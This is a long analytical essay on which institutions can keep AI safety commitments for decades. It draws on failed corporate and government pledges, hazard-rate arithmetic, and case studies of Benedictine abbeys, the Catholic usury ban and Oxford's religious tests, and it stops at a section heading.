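# Which institutions can credibly hold AI safety commitments for decades

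## What it takes to keep an AI safety commitment for fifty years

An AI safety commitment is a stated duty to do or not do something, which its maker intends to honour even when doing so becomes a disadvantage. For example, a company may promise not to train a system past a set level of danger without outside approval, or a government may require developers to test their models and report the results. The people who make these commitments usually leave office within a few years, but the danger lasts as long as anyone can build or copy the system. A commitment therefore needs a steward, an institution responsible for keeping it or making others keep it. A commitment is credible when informed outsiders have good reason to expect it to hold.

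Abbeys, universities, charitable trusts, central banks, constitutional courts and nuclear authorities have carried duties through many changes of leadership, with mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, have set special boards or trusts above their businesses for a similar purpose. The record in AI is short, and three well-known commitments, two from companies and one from a government, each ended within seven years.

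### Three commitments that ended early

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Fortune (2026) recounts that staff protested, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract. That June Google published AI principles that listed "AI applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The company called the principles "concrete standards", but in the same text it expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

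In February 2025, Google's blog post *Responsible AI* replaced the company's old AI principles with three broad tenets (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, collaborative progress) and dropped the list of excluded applications. The company cited global competition for AI leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape. It kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 Google confirmed a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", one day after more than 580 employees had signed a letter against it. This time management did not give way. Google still shows some restraint. It left a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, but outsiders learned of that decision only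 afterwards and have no published rule from which to predict the next one.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power of its chips) to the problem. Ten months later it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received anything close to the promised share and that leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year.

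The team also lost its protector, Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. As a board member, Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage worsened from then on, though one said the team had been short from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond, but Leike publicly complained of "struggling for compute", and a later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI's announcement had dedicated the compute to the problem, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said that many other teams would contribute. Because the promise had no agreed measure, OpenAI has a partial defence: it could argue that compute used by those other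 teams counted.

The U.S. government made its commitment a legal duty through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the training process, who held the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

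President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 revocations. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI. The duty was removed along with the rest of Biden's programme, and part of it has since been restored in weaker form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those of the Biden order, but the new order only invites companies to give the government 30 days with a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

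### Prohibitions, continuing duties and things held for later

These commitments asked for different things, and no single kind of steward suits them all.

Google's weapons pledge was a prohibition. A pause condition, under which a developer stops training if its model reaches some level of danger, works in much the same way. (Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped its own unilateral promise to pause in February 2026.) A prohibition is easy to keep on most days but very hard to keep when someone badly wants what it forbids. The institution responsible for it can be small and idle for years, provided that it learns in time when a breach is near and has the authority to refuse. The wording of the prohibition matters as much as the institution. Google's 2018 text excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and a general-purpose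 model on a military network might have been allowed even under that wording. The Next Web makes a related point about the 2026 deal, that Google's distinction between selling general access and building specific weapons may mean little on a classified network.

The reporting rules in the Biden order imposed a continuing duty, as testing, disclosure and inspection requirements do. Such a duty costs money every year and needs people who understand the current technology. It can end through open repeal, as this one did, or through neglect, when budgets shrink or a test becomes outdated while people still formally comply. The institution responsible for it needs steady funding, skilled staff and a right to see what the developer would prefer to keep private.

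Some commitments, like OpenAI's pledge of compute, promise to hold something for later use. The same applies to commitments of money, records, model weights or a share of future benefits. They mainly need a custodian. OpenAI kept the compute in its ordinary budget, which it reassessed every quarter, so keeping the pledge required about sixteen favourable budget decisions in four years. If a separate body had held the chips, or the money for them, management would have had to take them back openly. Instead, management only had to refuse requests for compute. A custodian needs secure title, safe storage and a clear rule for release, but not most of the technical judgement that an inspector needs.

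### Why sincere promises fail

A promise can fail even when its maker was sincere and never changed its goals, because a promise that is best to make now can become tempting to break once others have relied on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather that nobody built there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would settle elsewhere. But they expect that once houses are there, protecting them will be the sensible policy, so they build, and the government builds the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Before an invention exists, the public gains from promising the inventor a monopoly; afterwards it would gain more by letting everyone copy. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* adds that the public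 may come to dismiss announcements by officials with discretion as empty.

Short-sightedness is not the trouble. In Kydland and Prescott's account the official weighs the whole future correctly at every step. What is missing is anything that would make later officials care how the expectation of their choice shaped what people did earlier, because by then those earlier decisions are history. (The paper's formal model deals with inflation, which is why central banks have the most experience with the remedy.)

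The same argument applies to an AI laboratory that promises to stop training at a certain danger level. In response, legislators hold off on a statute, and cautious researchers agree to work there. By the time a model approaches that level, the laboratory has already had these benefits, and stopping can only hurt it. OpenAI's compute pledge fits this pattern fairly well. The announcement also advertised for researchers, and once they had joined, other projects could not use the chips they received.

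The Biden order ended because Trump disagreed with his predecessor, not because he was tempted to break a promise of his own. Google's case falls between temptation and disagreement, since the same company kept control but said that the world had changed. The two problems need different remedies. Taking the decision away from whoever will be tempted is enough to guard against temptation, and that person may even welcome it. Only entrenchment, meaning rules that make a commitment harder to change than an ordinary decision, helps against a successor who sincerely disagrees. That successor can fairly ask what right a predecessor has to bind him.

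Even a well-protected institution can fail from within. Fidelity is how closely an institution still follows its founders' purpose, and mission drift is the gradual loss of fidelity while the institution survives. According to Tech Brew's summary, insiders say OpenAI's charter no longer guides its behaviour. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to explain how drift can happen without anyone acting maliciously. In a company with many small shareholders, no single vote decides a takeover, so even an owner who would prefer a clean company feels little responsibility for the result and sells to a bidder who offers a high price and plans to run it dirtier. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and choose the dirtier, more profitable strategy first.

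Capture means that an outside interest comes to steer the institution that should restrain it. The Harvard chapter cites November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and employees with a large stake in the company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from superstakeholders.

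The same episode also illustrates legitimacy, which an institution has when the people affected accept its right to decide. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff did not accept the decision, and it was reversed within days. They may have revolted because their equity was at risk or because the board had not earned their consent. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from this episode which is right, and a steward has to be ready for either.

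### The arithmetic of fifty years

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that a commitment, or the body holding it, comes to an end. If h stays constant, the commitment gets through any one year with probability 1 − h, and through t years with probability (1 − h)^t. Small yearly risks add up to large ones:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
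|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.45% | 96% | 89% | 80% | 64% |

Commitments with a 2% chance of ending each year last fifty years on average, but only 36% of them last that long. For a commitment to have an 80% chance of lasting fifty years, its annual chance of ending, h, must satisfy (1 − h)^50 = 0.8. That gives an h of about 0.45%, or roughly one ending per 220 years of operation, and few organisations can show a record close to that.

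The three AI commitments lasted about six years and eight months, ten months, and just under fifteen months. That is three endings in less than nine years combined, or a hazard rate of about a third per year. This estimate is biased upward because these cases are known for having ended, while commitments that companies quietly keep don't get news coverage. Still, the true rate would have to be about seventy times lower than this estimate to reach 0.45% a year.

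A commitment is most at risk when leadership changes, so assuming a constant hazard is a simplification. Fifty years include at least twelve American presidential elections. If each brings a 10% chance of repeal, a commitment that depends on the president has a 28% chance of surviving twelve elections. To raise that to 80%, the risk at each election would have to stay below 2%. Companies and charities also change leaders, though not on a fixed schedule. The people responsible for a commitment can do more about a risk they can predict than about one spread evenly over the years.

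For a safety commitment to work in year fifty, the institution holding it must still exist, be faithful to its purpose, and be able to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of survival is 0.95, the chance that a surviving institution has stayed faithful is 0.7, and the chance that a surviving and faithful institution can still act is 0.6. The chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40%. Guaranteeing survival would raise this only to 42%, while raising the chance of being able to act from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 60%. If all three factors were equal, each would need to be about 93% to give 80% overall.

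The factors also affect one another. An institution that can stop a profitable project is worth capturing, so giving it more power may make it less likely to keep its commitment. An institution too weak to threaten anyone's interests may stay faithful for centuries.

### Six tests for a steward

Six questions follow from this, and they apply equally to an abbey, a court or a company board.

1. Endurance: how long have bodies of this kind lasted, and how many closed along the way?
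2. Fidelity: does the body still do what its founders set it up to do, or has it kept the name and changed the work?
3. Resistance to capture: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people who decide, and what do those people stand to gain?
4. Power to act: can the body find out what is going on, refuse permission, impose a penalty or withhold something of value?
5. Legitimacy: do those whom the body restrains, and the wider public, accept its right to do so?
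6. Ability to update: can it revise a rule as AI changes without giving up the purpose of the rule?

Endurance gives the survival factor in the calculation above. Fidelity and resistance to capture affect whether the institution keeps to its purpose. It also needs both power and legitimacy to act, and OpenAI's board had power but not enough legitimacy.

An institution can also have power without a lasting commitment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same administration that set up a voluntary review of new models also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government that can do this has ample means to enforce a safety rule, but it may not use them the same way ten years later.

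The need for updating is the test most specific to AI. Unlike a vow of poverty, a threshold of 10^26 operations needs technical revision, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The Biden order handled this sensibly by telling the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, while the duty to report stayed the same. But one president could revoke both the threshold and the duty. At Google, the same management could revise both the details and the prohibitions in the company's principles, and its stated willingness to adapt applied to both. A rule must be revisable to stay current, but outsiders can place little reliance on it if those it binds can change it at will. Much therefore depends on who may change which parts and how many others must agree.

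### The trouble with studying survivors

No AI commitment is old enough to show what lasts fifty years, so the evidence has to come from older institutions. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has collected data on them. *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, a talk by its then director, Alexander Rose, describes a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old. About 3,100 are in Japan, and 90% of companies that old have 300 employees or fewer. Among 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% are in the alcohol trade.

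The list does not show that a steward should be small, Japanese or a brewer, because it contains only survivors. To learn whether small size helps, one would need to know how many small firms existed 200 years ago and what became of them. If nearly all firms were small then, nearly all survivors will be small, whatever the effect of size. Drawing conclusions from survivors alone is an error called survivorship bias, and chance is enough to produce it. If 100,000 identical firms each had a 2% chance of closing each year, about 1,760 would still be trading after 200 years, and observers could find a plausible explanation for the survival of each.

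An institution's age is some evidence of how likely it is to last. Suppose its chance of ending in any given year is equally likely to be 5% or 0.45%. If it then survives fifty years, the odds become about ten to one in favour of the lower figure. That is a reason to trust an old university more than a new foundation with a similar charter. It is a much weaker reason to expect a new foundation to last if it copies the university's statutes, because the university may have survived for other reasons, such as land, a friendly state or luck. The Long Now Foundation finds that some of the longest-lived organisations, including the Catholic Church, offer some of the least portable lessons because their success is "too singular". It also notes on its project page that there are surprisingly few data-driven studies of why such bodies succeed.

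The evidence is more useful if it includes failures as well as survivors, such as abbeys that closed, trusts whose money ran out, and agencies that lost their independence. It also helps to examine which duties the survivors kept or dropped, since one old institution may have held hundreds of commitments and abandoned most of them. Rose himself warns that lasting a long time is "not inherently good" and that one has to ask what an institution perpetuates. An institution's age counts in its favor as a steward of AI safety only to the extent that it has kept its duties.

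## Benedictine abbeys and the Catholic Church

Benedictine monks live by a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century. Their abbeys are among the few old institutions whose failures researchers have counted. For *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) gathered the dates of every Benedictine men's abbey that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys had lasted an average of 604 years.

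The researchers then adjusted that figure in three ways. They started the clock no earlier than the year 1000, because a distinct Benedictine way of life had not formed before then. They ignored temporary closures, such as those under the Third Reich, since a community of monks can outlive the loss of its building. And where an abbey closed completely and reopened later, they counted separate foundations. Weltenburg, one abbey with 1,092 years of life in the first count, becomes three in the second, with 123, 675 and 94 years. The adjustments leave 150 foundations with a mean life of 463 years. (Even this is slightly flattering. The later starting date removes fourteen early abbeys altogether, and none of them had lasted 280 years.)

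| How the foundation ended | Number | Share | Mean life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 17% | 287 |
| Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and secularisation | 79 | 53% | 568 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 4% | 540 |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 13% | 387 |
| Change into another kind of body | 11 | 7% | 313 |
| Loss of control, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 |

The researchers call the last three rows agency problems, in which the people in charge served themselves or failed at the job and nobody stopped them in time. About 26% of the foundations fall into these rows.

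The 150 foundations existed for a combined total of about 69,400 years and had 125 closures, a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year. This is well below 0.45%, the rate that would give an institution an 80% chance of lasting fifty years. The rate for internal failures alone is about 0.06%, and no AI company has a comparable record.

### How an abbey governs itself

Rost and colleagues credit the order's governance, beginning with its written rule. Monks have argued for centuries about property, prayer and work, and some houses strayed far from the rule, but Rost and colleagues say the monks always returned to it.

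A candidate lives in the abbey for a few months, spends a year as a novice and then takes temporary vows for three years. He can then take solemn vows, which bind him and the community for life, but only if the existing members agree to admit him. Full members elect the abbot and vote on major decisions such as acquisitions. Between these votes, the abbot has real authority, and a council of insiders advises him. Abbots traditionally served for life, though some abbeys have recently limited the term to twelve years.

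Each abbey belongs to a congregation, a usually regional federation of abbeys, which sends monks from other houses to inspect it every four or five years. The order calls this a visitation. The visitors examine the finances and use interviews and questionnaires to ask about discipline, relations between the monks and their superiors, and abuse of authority. They know monastic life firsthand and do not answer to the abbot. It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI companies, because the people who know enough to carry out such an inspection mostly work for competitors.

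The study gives too little weight to the fact that a monk has a vote but no private share in the abbey's wealth. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff had enough leverage to reverse the board's decision, and many of them also held equity whose value depended on the outcome. Giving employees a voice protects a mission much better if they don't profit from abandoning it. Most of the eleven abbeys that changed into another kind of body illustrate the risk of private gain, since they became collegiate churches, whose members could own property.

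*A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010), by the same researchers, classified the abbots of Engelberg, a Swiss abbey founded in 1120, as good or poor according to the words historical chronicles used about them. Good abbots served 19.4 years on average and poor ones 7.5, so the community and its visitors (outside inspectors) seem to have been able to remove bad leaders who were nominally elected for life. Outside powers had manipulated the election of 67% of the poor abbots and 11% of the good ones. Before their election, 79% of the poor abbots had an undistinguished or bad record, compared with 6% of the good ones.

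These differences are large, but the sample is small and the causation could run the other way. A chronicler may have thought well of an abbot because he served for a long time. Outside powers may also have interfered most when an abbey was already in trouble, and the authors note that a poor abbot tended to leave problems for his successor. Still, the result on elections fits the general worry about capture, since controlling appointments is a good way to start controlling a steward.

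### What the long lives do not prove

The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that Benedictine governance caused the abbeys' long lives. The researchers left out the order's houses for women because these had different governance structures, but that difference would have made them a useful comparison. The follow-up paper contrasts the abbeys with American companies, noting that half of those listed between 1978 and 2004 had been incorporated for less than 23 years. But this compares the ages of firms, many of them still trading, with the complete lifespans of abbeys, most of which closed long ago.

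More troubling, the closures were clustered. Of the 79 foundations that outside forces ended, 19 closed between 1525 and 1563, during the Reformation and the peasant revolts. Another 57 closed between 1802 and 1812, nearly fifty of them in the first two years, when German rulers seized church property, partly to make up for land they had lost to France. By the study's dates, about 68 houses were open at the start of 1802, and 58 of them had closed ten years later. At a steady closure rate of 0.18% a year, only one or two would have closed.

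That changes what the 17% survival rate means. Of the 25 foundations still open, 19 date from 1834 or later and have never faced anything like 1803, although all but two of them had to get through the Third Reich. Six of the 131 older foundations survive, four in Switzerland and two in South Tyrol (Marienberg and the exiled community of Muri). None is in Bavaria or Baden-Württemberg. The Bavarian monks followed the same Rule and elected their abbots in much the same way, so the survivors seem to have differed from the rest mainly in which government they lived under.

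The main claim of Rost and colleagues is the narrower one that abbeys rarely destroyed themselves. The figures support this, with two reservations. First, an abbey that a prince closed in 1803 could not fail by itself in 1850, so the outside closures hide some internal failures that would have happened later. Second, internal and outside causes are hard to separate. Rost and colleagues concede that excessive wealth and a poor reputation may have turned politicians against the monasteries. They classify the end of St Gall in 1805 as mismanagement because the abbey had insisted on its old constitutional privileges, though a government closed it.

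The abbeys are decent evidence that good internal rules protect an institution from bad leaders. Such rules would not stop a state from seizing what an AI steward holds, and a hundred stewards under one government may all fall in the same year.

Survival is also a poor measure of fidelity. Four men governed Engelberg for all but about three years between 1421 and 1458. According to the chronicles, the first lived lavishly at the abbey's expense and the second was too soft. The third, Johann Strin, wasted its fortune and spent more time in Lucerne with women than in his monastery, and the fourth took office for political reasons. The abbey recovered, and about forty monks live there today. The survival table counts those decades the same as any others. If Engelberg had been the steward of a safety commitment in 1421, the commitment might well have failed long before the abbey recovered.

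### Costly membership

Nineteenth-century American communes allow a comparison that the abbeys do not, because some were religious and some were secular, and most of both kinds failed. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records on 83 communes to test the costly signalling theory of religion, which holds that demanding rituals and taboos help a group cooperate. Someone who gives up meat, property or contact with relatives shows commitment that is hard to fake, so the others can trust him to do his share of the work. The researchers counted such demands in each commune and compared the count with how long the commune lasted.

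The religious communes imposed more than twice as many burdensome requirements as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but there was no such relationship among the secular communes.

The second result is unexpected if sacrifice works only by putting off people who are not serious, because it should then work for socialists too. Sosis later suggested, following the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, that a sacred rule is hard to argue with because nothing that happens can refute it, whereas a secular rule has to be justified by its usefulness, and members can always decide that it is no longer useful. There are also more mundane explanations. Most secular communes were short-lived, which leaves less variation to explain, and a commune that was already doing well may have found it easier to ask a lot of its members.

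An AI safety body could ask its members for sacrifices, such as owning no shares in AI companies or not working for one within ten years of leaving. Such rules are worth having because they remove a temptation, but the evidence from the communes gives little reason to expect that they would also create the kind of loyalty that holds a religious order together. And a safety rule that nobody could question would be dangerous in a field where the facts change every few months.

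### The ban on usury

The wider Catholic Church has held moral commitments for much longer than any abbey, and its ban on usury is the best-documented case of what can happen to such a commitment. Usury originally meant any profit on a loan. The Church backed the ban with severe penalties. The Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial, and the Council of Vienne ordered in 1311–12 that anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was not a sin should be punished as a heretic.

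John T. Noonan's *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957) traces how theologians kept the ban on usury but worked out which payments did not fall under it. A lender could accept compensation if the loan had caused him a loss. Later he could also charge for the profit he had given up by not investing the money elsewhere, and in a commercial city almost any lender could point to such a profit. Others reached the same result by combining permitted contracts. In the "triple contract," an investor became a merchant's partner, insured his capital with the same merchant, and then sold him his uncertain profits for a smaller fixed sum. Each agreement was lawful, but together they amounted to a loan at a fixed rate, often 5%. Pope Sixtus V condemned the arrangement in 1586, but many theologians kept defending it by reading his condemnation narrowly.

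In 1745 Benedict XIV restated the old prohibition on charging interest, along with its exceptions. From 1830 the Roman authorities told confessors not to trouble people who took moderate interest. The Church's legal code of 1917 still held that a loan in itself gives no right to profit, but allowed lenders to charge the legal rate. The code of 1983 dropped the prohibition and required those who manage church property to pay the interest on their debts on time.

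The Church's change on usury could be called mission drift. Each step was small and defensible, and the Church still called usury a sin, but it eventually permitted almost everything the medieval councils had set out to stop. The Church also had its own financial interests, since popes borrowed from and banked with the great Italian banking houses.

The rival reading is that the Church kept the principle and applied it correctly to a new economy. On this reading, lenders who charged interest exploited villagers who borrowed to eat, but in an economy full of investment opportunities, a lender gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere, and a fair charge for that exploits nobody. Noonan argued in 1957 that the core doctrine, that it is wrong to profit from a loan without a just title to the profit, had not changed. What counted as a just title was always open to debate. In his later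 work he was more willing to speak of real change in the Church's moral teaching, and he defended such change as development.

Whether the Church kept its ban on usury depends on what the ban was for. Most of the exceptions were faithful to it if the purpose was to protect the poor from exploitation, but the Church gave that purpose up if it was to stop people from making money out of lending. The councils did not settle the purpose in a way that bound later theologians, who could therefore choose the one that suited their conclusion.

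A ban on training dangerous AI systems could weaken in the same way without anyone repealing it. A company would keep the ban's wording but decide, case by case, that it doesn't cover a model with good monitoring or one for government use, or that a rival's progress makes delay the greater danger. Some of those exceptions might be right. To tell which, outsiders would need a written statement of what the ban is meant to prevent, and someone outside the company would have to rule publicly on each exception.

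### The Vatican on artificial intelligence

The Church has recently made AI one of its main public concerns. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* insists that people remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and that it must be possible to hold someone accountable at each stage. It raises concerns about a few powerful companies controlling the technology. The note repeats Francis's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and his view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also calls for serious attention to some AI researchers' concern that such technology could threaten humanity's survival.

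Francis died that April. His successor told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen the name Leo partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), and the new pope thought that AI posed comparable challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*. It presents humanity with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city for the common good. It also discusses responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI, its use in weapons, work and unemployment, and the weakening of cooperation between states. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) describes the Vatican as "aggressively positioning itself as a central moral authority"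 on technology. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reports that the Holy See again stressed international cooperation in July.

This is a fair amount of continuity across a change of pope, but eighteen months is too short to prove much. The encyclical's first chapter describes the Church's social teaching as "a dynamic approach faithful to the Gospel". The usury theologians would have offered much the same defence.

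The Vatican has also become close to some of the people it is addressing. Church leaders have met executives from Google, LinkedIn and other Silicon Valley firms for nearly a decade in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). This contact gives bishops knowledge they lack and gives companies an association with the Church's moral standing, which they may find useful. So far it shows no sign of having softened what the popes write, and the Church does not depend on these firms for money or appointments, the usual routes to capture.

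There is little sign that it has changed what the companies do, either. *Antiqua et Nova* appeared on 28 January 2025, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons the following month.

### What a church could hold

A church is the wrong steward for continuing duties like testing and inspection, and it could not enforce a prohibition either. Medieval bishops could shut a moneylender out of the sacraments and the community that went with them, but modern bishops have no comparable hold over an AI company. They cannot enter a data centre, read a training log or demand the results of a safety test. Excommunication matters only to people who believe in it, and most of those who build and regulate frontier models are outside the Church's authority. Many would reasonably object to a religious body having a veto over them.

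It can remember a promise and keep repeating it in public, long after the company or ministry that made it would rather forget. It has a large audience to repeat it to, with about 1.4 billion Catholics, some of whom write code, invest in AI companies or vote. The Holy See can also speak as a state. It was among the first to ratify the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined that treaty, which gives a good idea of how far this sort of witness reaches when a government does not want to listen. (The same hope, that something like a priesthood could carry a warning across centuries, lies behind an old proposal for an "atomic priesthood" to guard knowledge of buried nuclear waste.)

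An abbey could take on the more modest and probably more useful job of keeping records. It could hold signed copies of a company's promises, its test results and its reasons for any exceptions, and publish them on a fixed date. Monks have kept libraries for over a thousand years, and the job needs no technical judgement and gives people little reason to take over the abbey. But the secularisation of 1803 emptied monastic libraries across Bavaria, so copies would have to be kept in several abbeys under different governments.

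## Universities

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted the Western institutions that date from 1520 or earlier and still exist "in recognizable forms, with similar functions and with unbroken histories". He found about 85, and 70 of them were universities. The others include the Catholic Church, the British Parliament and a few Swiss cantons. Labaree (2012), in *A System Without a Plan*, cites the count as a sign of how durable universities are.

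That proportion is partly due to how Kerr counted, because he listed each university separately but the Church only once. If he had also listed abbeys separately, Engelberg and many others would have qualified.

Kerr also left out the universities that closed. Europeans had founded about 50 universities by 1400, but only 32 were still active then, according to the University of Oxford's *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800*. Another 34 opened between 1400 and 1500, and 28 more between 1500 and 1550. If those 28 opened at an even pace, at most about 77 universities were open in 1520. For 70 of them to survive to Kerr's time, the hazard rate would have to be about 0.02% a year, a ninth of the abbeys' rate.

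Kerr's count of surviving universities is hard to believe unless it treats many refounded ones as unbroken. France abolished all its universities in 1793, including more than a dozen from before 1520, and did not restore them until 1896. Cologne's university closed in 1798 and reopened in 1919. Of the 35 German universities open in 1789, 18 disappeared in the revolutionary period, around the time German rulers were closing the abbeys. The 1,092-year lifespan given for Weltenburg abbey also counts a refounded institution as unbroken.

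New universities have often failed. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five American colleges founded before the Civil War survived. Later historians put the failure rate much lower, because the older lists included colleges that obtained a charter but never taught anyone. Even so, a university founded today to hold an AI safety commitment could not expect to be as likely to survive as Oxford.

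### Why universities last and their purposes change

A medieval university had a charter from a pope or a ruler, which let it own property and outlive its members. Endowments later gave it an income that didn't need yearly approval, though charity law limits how far a university can change a gift's purpose. Its teachers chose new teachers, as the masters of a guild did. New students arrived every year, paid fees, and had a reason to want the degree to keep its value.

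Labaree adds a political explanation. The medieval university stood between the Church and the state and used each for protection against the other. It could also strike or refuse to admit a candidate whom an outsider tried to impose. In the United States, he argues, the market took over the Church's role. Colleges had little state support, so they relied on tuition and gifts, and boards of laypeople separated them from the government.

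He also thinks American universities did well because they never settled on one purpose. They teach large numbers of undergraduates, pursue elite research and offer practical help to local industry, and this mixture keeps them from "becoming too focused on one set of goals to be adaptable". Such adaptability is a good reason to expect a university to exist in fifty years, but it gives little reason to expect the university to still be keeping a particular promise.

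Self-government makes a university more likely to drift from its founding purpose, because each generation of teachers hires the next. A founder can write the purpose into a charter, but later generations will interpret it. Suppose all the first teachers hold the founding purpose, and the share who hold it falls by a fifth with each new generation. After three generations 51% hold it, and after four 41%. Once its supporters are a minority, they no longer control new appointments, and the decline is likely to speed up.

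### How Oxford stopped being an Anglican university

Something like this happened at Oxford, where the law had protected a religious purpose for two centuries. The Act of Uniformity of 1662 required professors, heads of colleges and fellows (the senior members who govern a college) to declare that they would conform to the liturgy of the Church of England. Anyone taking the Master of Arts, a degree that gave its holders a say in governing the university, had to subscribe to the Church's Thirty-Nine Articles.

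Royal commissions examined Oxford and Cambridge from 1850. An Act of 1854 ended the religious tests for entering Oxford and taking a first degree, but kept them for the MA. Cambridge let nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, take the MA but barred them from its governing Senate. The historian Stuart Jones concludes in the University of Oxford's *The Abolition of Religious Tests* that defenders of the tests cared most about keeping Anglicans in control of decisions. Both universities remained Anglican institutions until 1871, though they had some non-Anglican students.

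The push for the next step came from inside the universities. Young fellows, nearly all raised Anglican, objected to holding posts that implied beliefs they had lost. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick resigned his Cambridge fellowship over this in 1869, although he was free to think and publish as he liked. At Oxford, reformers kept losing because country clergy dominated Convocation, the assembly of its MAs. They turned to Parliament, which alone could release fellows from the 1662 law.

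The UK Parliament's *Universities Tests Act, 1871* abolished religious tests for teaching posts, most other offices and every degree except those in divinity. Its definition of a religious test was more than twice as long as the one in the 1854 Act. The University of Oxford's *More free from objection* interprets this as an attempt to stop the university from reading the law narrowly, as it was prone to do.

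The Act also contained safeguards for the old purpose. Colleges had to keep up daily morning and evening prayer and give Anglican students religious instruction, and posts reserved for clergy stayed reserved. William Gladstone, the prime minister, who had long doubted the case for abolition, took over the bill partly to protect those clerical fellowships, which he thought enough to guarantee Anglican teaching. But the guarantee depended on clergy, or men bound to become clergy, remaining a majority of the fellows, and by Jones's account only about half of the office-holders were in holy orders by 1871. A new royal commission, which began work six years later, cut the clerical fellowships drastically, opened the headships to laymen and tied many fellowships to teaching a particular subject. Jones regards the commission's changes as more fundamental than the Act's.

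A fellow of Queen's College wrote in 1869 that people seldom or never made the 1662 declaration, though the law still required it.

Keble College received its charter in 1870 as an Anglican foundation. The Universities Tests Act 1871 did not constrain it because it had no endowment or fellows then. It admitted only Anglicans until the 1930s and had no lay head until 1980. Its founders were unusually committed, so the charter was not the only reason it stayed Anglican for so long, but control over admissions and the headship clearly helped.

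Few people today would want the religious tests back, and Parliament had a fair case that the universities belonged to the whole nation. An AI steward could face the same objection. Oxford's rules were hard to change from within, which protected the commitment until its opponents found support in Parliament, which could overrule the university.

### What historians blame in America

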